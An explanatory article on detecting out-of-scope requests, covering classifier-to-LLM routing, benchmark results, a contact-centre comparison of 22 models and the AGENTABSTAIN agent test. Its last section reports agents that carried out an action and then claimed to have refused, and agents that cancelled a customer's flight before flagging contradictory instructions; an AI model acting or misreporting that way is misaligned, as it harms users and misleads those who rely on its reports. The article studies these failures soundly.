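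However, the random wrong intents are probably easy to reject. The data have 42 intents, so three random wrong ones include the intent closest to the correct one only about 7% of the time. When a customer makes a near out-of-scope request, the classifier's three guesses will usually include the supported intent closest to it. Llama therefore sees few training examples of rejecting a closely related intent, the decision that matters most for near requests.

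On HINT3, the system's average F1 was 0.761, slightly above the 0.752 of the two-step remedy. Recall was between 74% and 84% on the three chatbots when the system passed on many requests. The overall recall of any routing system is

recall = (share of out-of-scope requests passed on) × (share of those that the large model rejects).

For the fitness-supplement chatbot, the first factor, the share of out-of-scope messages that reached Llama, varied from 70% to 96% depending on the threshold. At 70%, even a perfect model couldn't have raised recall above 70%. At 96%, most of the missed messages had reached Llama, which failed to identify them as out of scope.

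HINT3's out-of-scope messages include both near and far ones, which makes them easier to route than a set of only near ones. Sali and Toraman's figures suggest how routing would work on near requests. Their thresholded classifier caught 42.5% of the unsupported banking requests, so it was at least 90% confident that the other 57.5% belonged to a supported intent. If it sent a language model only the requests below that threshold, recall could not exceed 42.5%. GPT-4o with the sceptical prompt reached 84.0% because it checked every request. At least 49% of the unsupported requests that GPT-4o rejected were ones the classifier had confidently assigned to a supported intent.

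Sali and Toraman suggest saving money by consulting the language model only when the classifier is unsure. This would lose much of their method's benefit for near requests. The classifier confidently misclassifies "Freeze my card until Monday" because the request looks like a lost-card report. Measuring uncertainty in the embedding doesn't avoid this, because a request in the middle of the lost-card examples is easy to rebuild from typical embeddings.

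Routing can also do worse than the small classifier alone. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) fine-tuned five copies of BERT on ten examples per intent and measured how much the copies' probabilities varied. BERT alone treated every uncertain utterance as out of scope, while the routed system sent those utterances to a language model to decide.

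On TV show dialogues labeled with 30 intents, BERT alone had an out-of-scope F1 of 49%. Routing utterances to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lowered this to 28%. The language model could reject only utterances that BERT would have rejected anyway, so routing couldn't raise recall. It could help only by accepting supported utterances that BERT would have rejected, and this raised in-scope accuracy from 11% to 41%. The system was more useful overall, despite being worse at detecting out-of-scope requests.

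Castillo-López and colleagues then shortened the list of intents to BERT's most likely ones, taking as many as needed for their probabilities to add up to 85%. This hardly changed detection on the TV dialogues. In conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, which had eight intents, it raised DeepSeek-R1's out-of-scope F1 from 33% to 45%. The published percentages imply that this test had only 27 out-of-scope utterances, so the gain comes from only a few of them. The method cut the average delay by more than 40% with two other language models.

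### A "no intent" option and the models of late 2026

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, November 2026) is the newest large comparison. It tested 22 models for Dialpad, which provides contact-centre software. In one task, a model receives a customer's utterance and 4 to 21 options with descriptions, one of which is "no intent". Of the 762 utterances, 144 match no intent.

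Nine of the 22 models are decision models, a recent kind that returns one of the allowed answers, along with a probability for each, and writes no text. The other 13 are ordinary language models. None was given examples. The table shows a selection of the models.

| Model | Type | Supported requests classified correctly | Recall on "no intent" requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision | 83.3% | 86.8% |
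| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Language | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 87.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Language | 89.8% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 90.5% | 29.2% |
| OpenJev | Decision | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| JEV | Decision | 92.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Language | 77.3% | 0.7% |

Among the larger models, the best at classifying supported requests tend to be the worst at choosing "no intent". Most of this seems to reflect how readily each model chooses that option. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on supported requests is only six points lower than JEV's, but the share of unsupported requests it catches is 63 points higher. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on supported requests would pick OpenJev and miss almost three quarters of the requests that match no intent.

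Claude Haiku 5.5's 29.2% is also far below the 85.6% Haiku 4.5 reached on CLINC150. The two figures come from different tests and prompts, so they don't show that the newer model is worse. CLINC150 has been public for years and contains many requests that are unlike the supported ones. The contact-centre utterances are private but synthetic, and Laskar and colleagues don't report how closely the "no intent" utterances resemble the options. Sali and Toraman's results show that a more sceptical prompt can change recall by 20 points, and different wording might change how the models rank.

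This comparison includes only small or cheap language models because contact centres handle many requests. The most capable models of late 2026 might do better, but the results give no strong reason to expect that from size alone, since Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a single graphics processor, was close to the top.

The probabilities from decision models seem quite suitable for routing. On this task, JEV was 97.1% accurate when it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9, compared with 78.7% overall. In 12 of its 14 errors at that level of confidence, it assigned an intent to a "no intent" request. Those 12 are about 8% of the 144 "no intent" requests, so a system that sent everything below 0.9 to a larger model could still detect up to 92% of them, if the larger model recognised all those it received.

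That ceiling is much higher than the 42.5% for the BANKING77 classifier. JEV works from descriptions of the intents, which may make it less confident when a request only partly fits. The "no intent" requests may also be less similar to the supported ones than held-out banking intents are. Telling these explanations apart would require a test using only requests close to the supported ones. Nearly all of JEV's confident mistakes, which routing can't correct, were still out-of-scope requests that it missed.

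### Requests that no tool can serve

An AI agent has a list of tools instead of a list of intents. It can call several in a row, so a request is out of scope only if no combination of tools can fulfil it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 language models recognise this and seven other reasons not to act, such as a missing detail or contradictory instructions.

The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In the insufficient-tools category, each pair has one version that the agent can complete and one that lacks a necessary tool. For example, a user might ask for a Slack message when the agent has only email tools. The agent passes the pair if it carries out the possible task and refuses or asks for clarification on the impossible one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

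This was the easiest of the eight categories, with an average pass rate of 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 86.1%, GPT-5.5 passed 75.4% and GPT-4o passed 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every impossible task whose possible version they had completed. All 17 models were available by May 2026. Differences of a few points mean little, because each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each task once.

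These scores are encouraging for near requests, since a tool similar to the missing one often remains. An email tool may be available when the request is to send a Slack message, much as a classifier may have a lost-card intent when the request is to freeze a card temporarily. But intent names are often vaguer than tool descriptions, which usually state exactly what the tool does. An agent can also check whether a tool would achieve the request's concrete goal, while a classifier has only a few words to match against a label.

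Unlike a classifier, an agent can act before it notices a problem with the request. Across all eight categories, agents took the action and then claimed to have refused in 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate was about one in ten on tasks that involved changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues also found that agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when the user only wanted information. A bank's agent that can cancel cards therefore needs a check before the cancellation tool runs.
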